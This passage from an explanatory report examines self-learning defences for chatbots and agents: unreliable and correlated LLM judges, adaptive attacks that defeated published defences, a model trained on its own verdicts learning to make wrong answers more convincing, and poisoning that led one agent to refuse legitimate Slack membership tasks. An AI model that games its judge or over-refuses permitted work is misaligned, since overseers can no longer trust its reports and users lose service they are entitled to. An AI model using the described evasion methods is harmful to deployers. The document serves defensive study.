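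In a one-off test, a judge's mistakes distort the result, but researchers can correct it afterwards if they know how often the judge errs. In a learning loop, each verdict also determines what the defence learns. If the judge misses a breach, the defence is not updated and the same attack will work again. After a false alarm, the defence learns to block something legitimate.

Either mistake can shape later rounds. Suppose the bank's judge wrongly flags a rhymed birthday greeting, and the loop writes a rule against such greetings. The rule then blocks them before the chatbot answers, so no more of them reach the judge and the mistake goes uncorrected. In self-play, a wrong verdict distorts both sides' rewards. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes a system where one judge scores each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). The attacker's reward is (score − 1) ÷ 4, and the defence's reward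 falls as the attacker's rises. If the judge gives a harmful answer a score of 1, the attacker gets no reward and the defence gets the highest reward, even though the attack worked.

When breaches are rare, false alarms add up for a judge just as they do for a filter. Suppose the bank's software picks out 1,000 suspicious conversations, of which 100 contain real breaches, and the judge misjudges 10% of each kind. It labels 90 of the real breaches and 90 of the 900 harmless conversations as breaches, so half of the lessons are wrong.

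### How often judges are wrong about harmful answers

Recent judges do fairly well when nobody is attacking the model. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5's safety verdicts matched manual labels for 269 of 300 everyday conversations (89.7%). SISF's judge detected every harmful answer in its test, but this is weaker evidence because Slater used simulated answers instead of ones from real attacks.

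Jailbreaks are harder to judge. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight judges the same 900 answers to 100 harmful requests, each disguised in nine ways. The judges had to label each answer as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on the judge.

Llama 3.1 8B classified none of 900 answers from a second model as compliance, while the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified 128 that way. The two still agreed on 78.0% of the answers because most were plain refusals. A bank that chose its judge by agreement rate alone might pick Llama, and its loop would then learn nothing from those 128 answers.

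Llama and two other small judges labelled most of the compliant answers as evasions. Many of the attacks hide harmful content in a story or a historical account, and the judges' instructions list fiction and educational overviews as forms of evasion. The small judges apparently reacted to the disguise, although Bin Safi did not test this explanation by changing the instructions. The five larger judges agreed more closely, but the compliance rates they reported still differed by a factor of two or more.

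The experiment has no definitive set of correct labels, but human annotators found compliance in about 27% and 28% of the two models' answers, while the reference judge found it in 17% and 15%. These estimates suggest that even the reference judge misses many breaches, although they come from samples of only 99 and 89 answers.

Judges can also err in the other direction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges with human labels for 6,642 answers that four models gave under five kinds of attack. On a balanced sample, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges did only slightly better. Earlier tests had shown much higher agreement with people, but an attack can distort an answer until it no longer resembles the examples a judge learned from. A judge can also do well on one model's answers and badly on another's.

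That result probably understates how well judges perform in everyday use. The researchers labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, because checking the rest would have cost too much. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. All four judges also date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

A judge's standard of harm may also differ from its owner's. Few people would call a share tip dangerous, but the bank forbids it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found that they were unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety differed from their prior assumptions. So the bank can't assume that its judge will enforce a written ban on share tips.

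### Judging prompt injections

With prompt injection, the judge's task is often simpler: deciding whether the agent followed the hidden instructions. *VPI-Bench* (2025) tests agents that operate a computer and can encounter malicious instructions on the screen. On 100 hand-labelled runs, a majority vote of judges was 98% accurate about whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and 95% accurate about whether it had completed it. With only 100 runs, the true accuracy for completion could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

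*MobileWorldSafety* (2026) reports a similar result for phone apps. A judge agreed with a human expert on 70 of the 76 runs that software could not classify by itself. Most of the disagreements were about whether the agent had read the injected text.

Very short answers are harder to judge automatically. In *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026), a judge agreed closely with people on 100 outputs from two benchmarks. On a third benchmark, with answers such as "yes" or "no", judges often mistook legitimate replies for successful attacks, so the researchers used keyword matching instead.

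### What a panel of judges adds

An owner can ask several judges and take the majority verdict. If each of three judges is wrong with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong when two or all three of them are wrong:

P(wrong majority) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 0.1, this gives 3 × 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.001 = 0.028, or 2.8%. Of the bank's 1,000 suspicious conversations, the panel would label about 97 real breaches and 25 harmless conversations as breaches, so about a fifth of the lessons would be wrong, compared with half for a single judge. But if the three judges always make the same mistakes, the panel is wrong 10% of the time, like a single judge, and costs three times as much.

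Real models fall between these extremes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means identical errors. With a correlation of ρ, the chance that two particular judges are both wrong is:

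P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

For p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.56, the probability that two given judges are both wrong is 0.01 + 0.56 × 0.09 = 0.060. Two wrong judges are a majority of three, so the panel would be wrong at least 6.0% of the time, more than twice the rate for independent judges. This fits the measured results, in which the three models were wrong 8% of the time on average and their majority was wrong 6.7% of the time. The majority of three independent judges with the same accuracy would be wrong only about 1.8% of the time.

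The panel did worse on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Its members were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 80% of the time.

Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%, whereas nine independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

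Choosing the most accurate models doesn't solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The more accurate models had more errors in common. A panel like Morgan Stanley's, which gives the most weight to the models with the best benchmark scores, could therefore favor judges that share the same mistakes.

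These four studies don't test judges on whether an attack succeeded, so their exact figures may not apply to a security panel. *A Coin Flip for Safety* does, and its judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a verdict that contradicted the human labels. When three of the four judges were wrong, the fourth was usually wrong too.

Adding weaker models to a panel of judges can help, because they make different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 67.3% to 71.3% on the safety dataset and from 90.0% to 91.5% on the other dataset. The datasets contain 300 and 400 pairs, so gains of this size could be due to chance.

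### Whether an attacker can sway the judge

The judge reads the protected model's answer, so an attacker who writes the request can try to get text into that answer that affects the verdict. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) describes a framework for testing such manipulation. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, judges were vulnerable across many tasks and model families when 15 attack methods were tested on 12 models with this framework. Changing only the template for the judge's instructions shifted resistance by up to 40 percentage points. A commercial judge from Alibaba withstood conventional attacks, but a combination of two methods raised its average scores from about 1.5 to more than 6.

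Training a judge specifically for safety helps it resist crude manipulation. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), the simplest change to the judged answer swayed a general-purpose judge but mostly failed against dedicated safety judges. If manipulation makes the judge miss a breach, the attack succeeds and the learning loop also loses the example it needed to prevent the next one.

### When one judge guides the updates and scores the result

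A system trained to score well with an automatic judge can raise its score by improving or by producing more of the outputs that the judge wrongly accepts. If the same judge also measures the result, its scores can't distinguish between the two.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) demonstrated this with school mathematics, where software can check each answer. A small model wrote answers, judged them itself and trained to produce more of those it had accepted. It learned to make its wrong answers more convincing, so the share it accepted rose from 72% to 94% while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

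A stricter panel did not solve the problem. Zhou showed the answers to three models from different families and accepted only those that all three approved. This panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap between pass rate and accuracy did not grow.

Zhou had deliberately suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, which left more room for a gap. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so:

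pass rate − true accuracy ≤ 1 − true accuracy

When a model is right 20% of the time, the judge can overstate its performance by up to 80 percentage points. When the model could reason normally and was right 84% of the time, the limit was 16 points and the measured gap was 9. The same arithmetic applies to a security system. If a defence really stops 95% of attacks, its judge can overstate that by at most 5 points, but that is enough to make a defence that lets through one attack in 20 appear perfect.

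*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows a similar effect in security tests. One attack tries many variations of a request and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful. It had the highest reported success rate of the attacks in one comparison, but the lowest after correction for false alarms. A defence trained on those apparent successes would learn from many harmless answers.

Faults in the surrounding software can also raise a score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of program code closer to human ones. One rewrite replaced all the scoring instructions with a placeholder. The scoring software could no longer read the judge's replies, so it recorded a default rating of 3 out of 5 each time. This happened to reduce the average error against the human ratings from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop adopted the broken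 version.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to score the result with a separate judge that never guides the updates. Slater estimates that a run of SISF on 520 attack prompts cost $2–3, including the model that wrote the rules, so scoring a few thousand answers again would be fairly cheap. But in Zhou's experiment, judges that were not used in the training also accepted many of the wrong answers, so a separate judge may reveal only some of the errors.

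Zhou found a more effective remedy for mathematics. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the model's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers instead of 71.9%. The judge could then compare two numbers. A chatbot can refuse a request for share tips in many acceptable ways, so it is not clear that this method would work for security.

People can measure the judge's mistakes by labelling answers themselves, but they may have to read many answers to find a missed breach. Suppose the bank's chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers, of which 1,000 are breaches, and the judge misses 100 of them. If staff read 1,000 randomly chosen answers that the judge had passed, they would have only about a one in ten chance of finding a missed breach. False alarms are much easier to find, because staff need to read only the flagged answers.

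The bank could instead test its judge on breaches that staff have already confirmed, including the newest disguises. It could also follow Bin Safi's recommendation to count how often the judge uses each label, which costs nothing. Llama labelled 180 answers as evasions and none as compliance, and those counts alone were a reason to read some of the answers.

The most direct way to judge an attack on an agent is to check what the agent did. If an injection tries to make an agent send a file, software can look in the records for the file and the recipient, and persuasive wording in the agent's answer won't change the result. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) scores attacks by the agent's actions and the emails it sent. When the outcome is free text, a judge sees only the relevant part, such as the body of one email, and answers one yes-or-no question about it. This reduces an attacker's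 opportunity to influence the verdict but doesn't eliminate it.

Such checks take work, because someone has to define the harmful effect for each scenario. They may also miss things that matter. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which attackers had to make an agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, hide it from the user. Software could check the action, but a judge had to decide whether the agent's reply concealed it, so 32 of the 41 scenarios used both kinds of check.

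An owner who uses both a judge and mechanical checks also has to decide what happens when they disagree. Wahi lets a failed mechanical check block an update even if the judge approves it. The bank could apply this rule to an agent that moves money. But share tips leave no trace except their words, so to teach its chatbot not to give them, the bank would still need a judge and people to check the judge's verdicts.

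## Does the protection hold when attackers adapt?

Most of the results so far come from fixed lists of attacks. Such results overstate protection, because a real attacker responds to what the defence blocks. Adaptive attackers have beaten most of the static defences researchers have tested against them. A defence that learns can close a gap once someone finds it, but CAITLYN's test of this ends before the attacker can respond to the update.

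### Knowledge, feedback and number of tries

The danger from an adaptive attacker depends on what the attacker knows, how much each attempt reveals and how many attempts the attacker can make. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. At the highest level, the attacker can read the model's weights and follow its internal calculations. At the middle level, the attacker sees the output and numerical scores, and at the lowest, only the final answer. A customer of the bank would have the lowest level of access, unless the bank used a public guardrail that the customer could download and study.

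Results for a defence called MELON show how much it can help an attacker to know a defence's design. MELON runs an agent a second time with the user's task replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from a hidden instruction, and MELON flags it. On one model, an automatic attacker that did not know this design succeeded in 76% of scenarios. An attacker that knew it found instructions that took effect only in the first run, and succeeded in 95%.

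A score helps an attacker more than a yes-or-no verdict because it also shows whether a failed attempt came closer to working, and so which changes to keep. If the defence reveals no score, the attacker can have another model rate each failed attempt from the agent's visible replies.

### What repeated tries do

If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

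P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

SISF, the defence that writes a rule after each failure, let through 0.27% of attacks. At that rate, an attacker would have a 24% chance of at least one success in 100 tries and about a 93% chance in 1,000 tries (1 − 0.9973¹⁰⁰⁰).

This calculation roughly fits an attacker who sends 1,000 unrelated requests and would accept any harmful answer, but not one who wants a particular answer, because some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. Suppose that 1% of harmful requests succeed 27% of the time and the rest never do. The average success rate is still 0.27%, but an attacker who tried every request 1,000 times would get answers to only 1% of them.

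Repeating a request also helps an attacker only if something changes between tries. According to *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), the change has to come from random variation in the wording, or from randomness in the target or its defence. If the bank's chatbot always gives the same reply to the same words, a request that fails once will fail every time.

There is also no reliable rule for predicting the result of many tries from a few. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses earlier experiments in which average success followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in tries divided the negative logarithm of the success rate by the same factor. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports no clean power law for the same kind of jailbreak. A test with 100 tries is therefore weak evidence of what would happen after 10,000.

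A judge's false alarms also add up over repeated tries. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers sent unchanged requests many times. The apparent success rate was 100% when the judge checked only for refusal phrases, 50% with a stricter judge, and 42% in an informal manual review.

Adaptive attackers learn from their failures, so the chance of success changes from one try to the next:

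P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each try starts with a 0.27% chance of success and that chance doubles after every 100 tries, the attacker has a 98% chance of succeeding within 400 tries, compared with 66% without learning. If the defence learns from the failed tries instead, and the chance halves after every 100, the attacker's total chance of success never exceeds 42%, however long the attack continues. These rates of learning are invented, but they show how much the attacker's success depends on which side learns faster.

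### Twelve defences that adaptive attackers beat

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked 12 published defences. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the protected model on known attacks, and some put a filter around it. The other two, MELON and Data Sentinel, rely on a test that is meant to be hidden from the attacker.

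The attackers worked in a loop that resembles a defence's learning loop. They proposed an attack, scored the result, kept the best attempts and used them to write the next ones. The researchers ran this loop in several ways:

- In the search attack, a language model rewrote earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the target per scenario.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, an attacking model had 32 sessions of five tries for each case, and its weights changed with the results.
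- In a public competition, more than 500 people attacked defended agents for $20,000 in prizes.

They also used a method that needs the model's internal calculations, but only against one defence.

Most of the defences were originally published with attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. On MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, a fixed attack worked 2% of the time and the search attack worked 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attack reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so these figures do not depend on a judge's mistakes.

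The next table gives results for the search attack in 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, with each defence protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 Mini. The median covers only scenarios in which the attack eventually worked.

| Defence | Gemini: fixed attack | Gemini: search attack | Gemini: median queries to success | Gemini: ordinary tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
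| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search attack succeeded in three-quarters of the scenarios. Anyone who tested only with the fixed attack would have concluded that the model was safe.

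PIGuard, a filter, gave Gemini the most protection. It cut the search attack's success rate from 100% to 71% and raised the attacker's median number of queries from 13 to 46. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed by almost half, from 74% to 39%.

People did even better than the software. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could attempt a scenario and the software had a single run. Even so, the competition confirms that a low success rate per try gives little protection. In one challenge with GPT-5 Mini and Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2% of submissions worked, close to SISF's rate, but that was enough to beat the defence.

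None of the 12 defences learned during these tests, and Nasr and colleagues describe none that learns after release. Several had been trained on attacks beforehand. One of these, Data Sentinel, had been trained with a min-max objective, as in self-play, but the attackers still got past it every time. Their attacking model did badly at first, then found a few examples that partly worked and quickly refined them.

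These results are therefore strong evidence against defences that stay fixed while an attacker practises on them, but they do not show how well a defence that keeps learning would hold up. The paper also lists AGrail, a guardrail meant to keep learning, among the defences that developers have tested on fixed sets of known attacks.

### Tests in 2026

Newer models resist longer, but more tries still help the attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the most robust model and the strongest attacker. Attacks against it succeeded 13% of the time when the attacker had 150 queries and 34% at the full query budget, so a test that stopped at 150 queries would have measured less than half of the full-budget success rate.

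*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that changed its strategies over hundreds of rounds to make models reveal secrets. The researchers tested nine defence configurations against more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but an output filter written in ordinary code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

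The filter probably had an easier task than the bank's guardrail would, because a program can search an answer for a known password, but a share tip contains no fixed string to search for. The bank could use such a filter to protect account numbers and would still need a guardrail for investment advice.

### CAITLYN against an attacker who could read its rules

Liang and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker adapts to rules a defence wrote for itself. They took 113 injections that CAITLYN was blocking after it had learned four new rules. A language model then tried to rewrite each injection to get past the defence. The model could read the four rules and had up to five tries per injection, but after each try it was told only "blocked" or "missed".

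| Outcome | Injections |
|---|---|
| Could not be altered enough to escape | 50 |
| Escaped within five tries | 38 |
| Still blocked after five tries | 25 |
| Total | 113 |

The 50 injections that the attacker could not alter each contained a target, such as a command or address, that itself matched a rule. The experiment required every rewrite to keep its original target. A real attacker could often choose another address, so this condition probably made CAITLYN look stronger. Of the 63 injections that the attacker could alter, 38 escaped, or 60%.

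Five tries is also far fewer than the 800 queries in the search attack. If every try had the same independent chance of success, 60% after five tries would imply 99% after 25. The injections that had not escaped after five tries were probably harder cases, so the real figure would be lower, but more tries would presumably have let more of them escape.

Liang and colleagues then gave CAITLYN the 38 escaped injections and let it learn once more. It wrote one new rule, which caught all 38, but the false positive rate rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. At that rate, the service in the earlier example would wrongly block about 20,000 of its 999,000 legitimate requests, up from about 4,000.

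The recovery is real, but the test was easy because it reused the 38 injections that CAITLYN had just received as examples, and CAITLYN accepts a proposed rule only if the rule matches every example. The experiment did not test the new rule on fresh rewrites or give the attacker another turn against it. If each further round added 1.6 percentage points to the false positive rate, CAITLYN would block a tenth of legitimate requests after six rounds in total. One round is too little evidence to predict that, but an owner should watch the false positive rate.

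These figures also cover only the detector. The researchers did not run the rewritten injections on an agent, so some that escaped detection might not have worked.

### What changes when the defence learns too

An attacker can find out what a learning defence has learned by probing it. If the bank's filter blocks a rhymed request on Wednesday that it let through on Tuesday, the attacker can infer that the bank has noticed, and can vary the rhyme until another version works. The limits of narrow rules are easy to find this way. CAITLYN's attacker could read the rules as well as probe them, so CAITLYN's results don't show how well an attacker would do with only the filter's yes-or-no answers.

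A defence cannot learn from successful attacks that nobody notices. In CAITLYN's test, the researchers gave the defence every injection that got past it, but a real attacker would not report them. GuardrailAgent, the defence that stores examples, could learn from only the 15.9% of missed jailbreaks that its output filter detected.

If each use of an attack had a 15.9% chance of being noticed, the attack would work about six times on average before GuardrailAgent stored it (1 ÷ 0.159 = 6.3). But a filter that misses an attack once will probably miss it again, so some attacks could work indefinitely. The defence would keep improving only against attacks that are easy to notice.

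Updates can still stop attacks that worked on earlier versions. Most of the injections that Google had developed against Gemini 2.0 failed on Gemini 2.5, although in one setting a new search for injections succeeded almost as often as before.

Attackers can reuse methods as well as finished attacks. In the *Agent Swarms* tests, attackers did better when they kept a shared store of strategies and added to it as they worked. Most strategies in such a store would still be usable after an update that blocks particular wordings.

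Leaving a defence unchanged is worse than updating it. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that two adaptive jailbreak tools defeated both Llama Guard 3 and SafeHarbor, a defence that looks up safety rules in a stored memory. Neither defence changed during the attack, so the attacker kept learning about a fixed target. Storing rules removes this disadvantage only if the rules are updated as quickly as the attacker adapts.

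A fairer test of a learning defence would let both sides keep adapting, but let the defence learn only from failures it detected itself. Such tests are uncommon. *ACEA* (2026), which proposes an arena where any attacker can be tested against any defence, describes automated red-teaming research in which the defender stays fixed or changes only periodically. Both sides adapt in self-play systems such as *DARWIN*, but the training software identifies the successful attacks for the defence.

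### Does some prompt always get through?

Experiments can show that a defence fails, but not that it would stop every attack. Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that every finite set of guardrails has some prompt that gets past it. His proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev is a senior scientist at NIST, which announced the peer-reviewed version of the paper in June 2026.

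The main version assumes an ideal system with unlimited computing power that accepts prompts of any length. A policy divides prompts into acceptable and forbidden ones. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words. A "checker" is a program that confirms a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits".
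2. Only a finite number of programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Now write a program that searches all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. As soon as the checker confirms the statement for some x, the program outputs that x and stops.
4. This program is short. It contains some fixed code and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write. If n is 1,000,000, that is 20 bits.
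5. For a large enough n, the program is shorter than n bits. If it ever output a prompt x, it would prove the confirmed statement about x false. The checker can therefore never confirm the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

The steps in Vassilev's proof show that the checker cannot verify certain truths about the length of programs. But a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that outputs it. Vassilev concludes from the unverifiable truth that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but he does not prove that this follows. By his own definition, the policy blocks the forbidden prompts in the proof.

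The conclusion also depends on the defence having to let legitimate requests through. A filter that blocks everything is a finite guardrail, and no prompt gets past it.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that decides whether an agent may run a given program, and defines danger by what the program does. Such a guardrail can block every dangerous program only by also blocking some harmless ones, because no program can tell the two apart in all cases. A finite list of banned programs always leaves out some dangerous ones, because there are infinitely many. The result concerns programs, so it does not apply directly to a filter that reads requests for share tips.

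Vassilev extends his argument to real systems, which limit the length of prompts. A complete list of forbidden prompts then exists in principle, but nobody could write it. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different sequences of 20 words, and current models accept far longer prompts. The number of possible prompts is the practical obstacle, whether or not the step from unverifiable truths to successful attacks is valid.

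### Whether endless updating escapes the limit

The argument still applies to a defence that keeps learning, because the version running at any moment is finite. Suppose each day's version blocks every forbidden prompt up to a certain length, and that limit grows by one word a day. The defence would eventually block every forbidden prompt, but on any given day infinitely many longer ones would still work, and an attacker needs only one of them.

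Automating the updates doesn't change this. If the update loop takes in nothing from outside, its original rules and updating program together form one finite program, and the same argument applies to it. New attack reports and human decisions add information that the original program lacked, but each version they produce is still a finite program, so the argument applies to that version too.

The argument does not show which prompt will work or how long it would take to find. It applies equally to a defence that falls after 13 queries and one that falls after 13 trillion. That difference matters greatly to the bank, and only experiments can measure it. Vassilev notes that his proof gives attackers no recipe, and that prompts that worked against an old policy may fail against an updated one.

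### Raising the attacker's costs and limiting the damage

According to NIST, Vassilev advises constant red teaming, continuous updates, and preparations that limit the damage and speed up recovery when an attack succeeds. He wants to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can spend.

If each attack attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c ÷ p on average. At one cent per attempt and SISF's attack success rate of 0.27%, that is $3.70. Cutting the success rate to a tenth would raise the cost to $37, which would still deter few criminals. The owner can also make each attempt more expensive, for example by closing accounts after repeated blocked requests, although some legitimate customers would lose their accounts too.

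The attacker can also reuse a successful attack. If an attack that cost $3.70 to find earns $1 each time, it becomes profitable on the fourth use. An update after the third use would leave the attacker with a loss. Probably the strongest economic argument for a learning defence is that it can reduce the number of times an attack works, even if it cannot prevent the first success. But it must detect the attack early, and an attack that no longer works on the bank may still earn money elsewhere. Vassilev warns that once a weakness is found in one company's system, attackers usually soon try it on others.

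Limiting the damage makes each successful attack less valuable. The bank could require the customer to confirm outside the chat before an agent sends money to a new recipient. An injection that the filter missed could then make the agent propose a payment but not complete it. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so a new disguise alone would not defeat it.

Some agents have limits of this kind built into their design. In CaMeL, the agent plans its actions before it reads untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their search tests because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that these designs suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. An agent that must read an email before deciding what to do cannot plan all its actions in advance.

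Controls outside the model need adaptive tests as well. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises developers for testing these controls mostly on attacks that predate them. An attacker who knew the bank's payment rule might stop trying to pay a new recipient and look for a harmful action that needs no confirmation, such as changing the address on an account.

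## Can attackers teach the defence the wrong lesson?

A defence that learns from attacks lets attackers influence some of what it learns, which is known as poisoning. In an attack on availability, a saboteur might try to make the bank's guardrail block legitimate customers, for example by getting it to treat every question about transfers as fraud. In an attack on integrity, a fraudster might try to make it allow an attack that it would otherwise stop. In tests on self-improving defences, attacks on availability have worked much better than attacks on integrity.

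### Lessons from older learning systems

Poisoning is older than today's language models. In 2006, Newsome and colleagues attacked programs that learn to recognise computer worms, and in 2008 Nelson and colleagues attacked a learning spam filter. To attack a spam filter's availability, a spammer can fill junk messages with ordinary business words such as "invoice" and "meeting". If the filter trains on those messages as spam, it may start to block real business email. The spammer needs no access to the filter, because its users mark the messages as spam.

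Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much effort an attack on integrity takes against a simple detector. The detector represents each piece of network traffic as a point and uses the average of past points, c, as its centre. It accepts a new point x if the distance to the centre is at most r. Because normal traffic changes over time, the detector also updates the centre. One version gives each new point a fixed weight of 1/n:

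c′ = c + (x − c)/n

An accepted point lies at most r from the centre, so it moves the centre by at most r/n. The attacker therefore needs at least nD/r points to move the centre by a distance D. Suppose n is 1,000 and the attacker wants the detector to accept an attack that lies 3r from the centre. The centre has to move by 2r, which takes at least 2,000 points. The attacker places each point just inside the boundary, on the side nearest the attack, so the detector accepts it.

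A detector that averages over all past data is harder to move, because each new point counts for less than the one before. If it starts with n points, m attack points move the centre by about r × ln(1 + m/n), so a shift of D takes about n(e^(D/r) − 1) points. With n = 1,000, the two versions compare as follows:

| Shift the attacker needs | Points needed, fixed weight | Points needed, average over all past data |
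|---|---|---|
| 2r | 2,000 | About 6,400 |
| 5r | 5,000 | About 147,000 |
| 10r | 10,000 | About 22 million |

The attacker's effort grows in proportion to the distance in the first version and exponentially in the second. But a detector that never discards old data also adapts slowly to legitimate changes, such as traffic from a bank's new app.

Both calculations assume that the attacker supplies every point, but in practice ordinary traffic pulls the centre back. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the points and the detector accepts all the ordinary ones, the centre settles at an average shift of rν/(1 − ν). An attacker with a tenth of the traffic can move the centre by only about 0.11r, and a shift of 2r would take two-thirds of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov conclude that an owner can make poisoning arbitrarily difficult by limiting the attacker's share of the traffic or the false positive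 rate that the attack may cause.

Their detector learns from what it accepts, so an attacker influences it by going unnoticed. Piet and colleagues' jailbreak detector has a similar weakness in principle, because it labels its own training data and a jailbreak it misses enters the next round as a legitimate request. Most of the other loops described here learn from failures they detect, so an attacker can influence them through attacks that are caught.

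### How SED turns an attack into a policy

*Self-Evolving Defense* describes one such loop, called SED, which protects an AI agent without changing its weights. After each task, a judge reads the user's request, the agent's actions and the results from its tools. If the judge finds harm, it describes what went wrong, and a language model turns that description into up to three policies. Each policy states when it applies, what signs to look for and how to respond.

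Suppose an instruction hidden in an email makes the bank's agent send money to a stranger. SED might write a policy telling the agent to ignore payment requests that appear only in an email and to carry on with the customer's task. It then files the policy in a tree, with general policies above specific ones. It can also merge it with an existing policy or group several similar policies under a broader one. Before the next task, SED selects up to three policies close in meaning to the request and adds them, along with the broader policies above them, to the agent's instructions. The agent has to apply these policies itself.

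Broad policies help SED stop attacks that use new wording. On the AgentDojo benchmark, SED reduced the attack success rate against DeepSeek V4 Flash from 49.0% to 0.42%. It also reduced the success rates of the two adaptive jailbreak tools that defeated Llama Guard 3 and SafeHarbor, from 98% to 17.8% of harmful requests for one and from 50% to 7.8% for the other. Continued learning also helped in a separate test with another model, where 23.4% of attacks succeeded without SED, 13.4% when its memory stopped changing after the first 100 harmful requests, and 9.4% when it kept learning.

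The AgentDojo figure may be too favourable. SED's developers write that its judge never sees the benchmark's answers. But *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) reports that the released code for this test uses AgentDojo's own checker to decide which episodes SED learns from. An owner would have no such checker in real use.

### How one attack made an agent refuse legitimate requests

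Noor and Jiang replaced the checker with SED's judge and then tried to poison the defence. They ran an agent based on Nemotron, a model with 30 billion weights, in AgentDojo's simulation of the office messaging service Slack. They hid an instruction in content the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent followed the instruction, the judge correctly reported harm, and SED learned from the episode.

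The right lesson would have been to ignore membership changes that come from untrusted content. SED instead produced policies that treated membership changes as unsafe even when the user had asked for them. The researchers compared the poisoned SED with a control version that had learned from a different injection. They froze the memory of both and ran each version ten times:

| | Control | Poisoned |
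|---|---|---|
| Legitimate invitation and membership tasks completed | 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Runs that failed at least one of these tasks | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Unrelated tasks completed | 100% | 100% |

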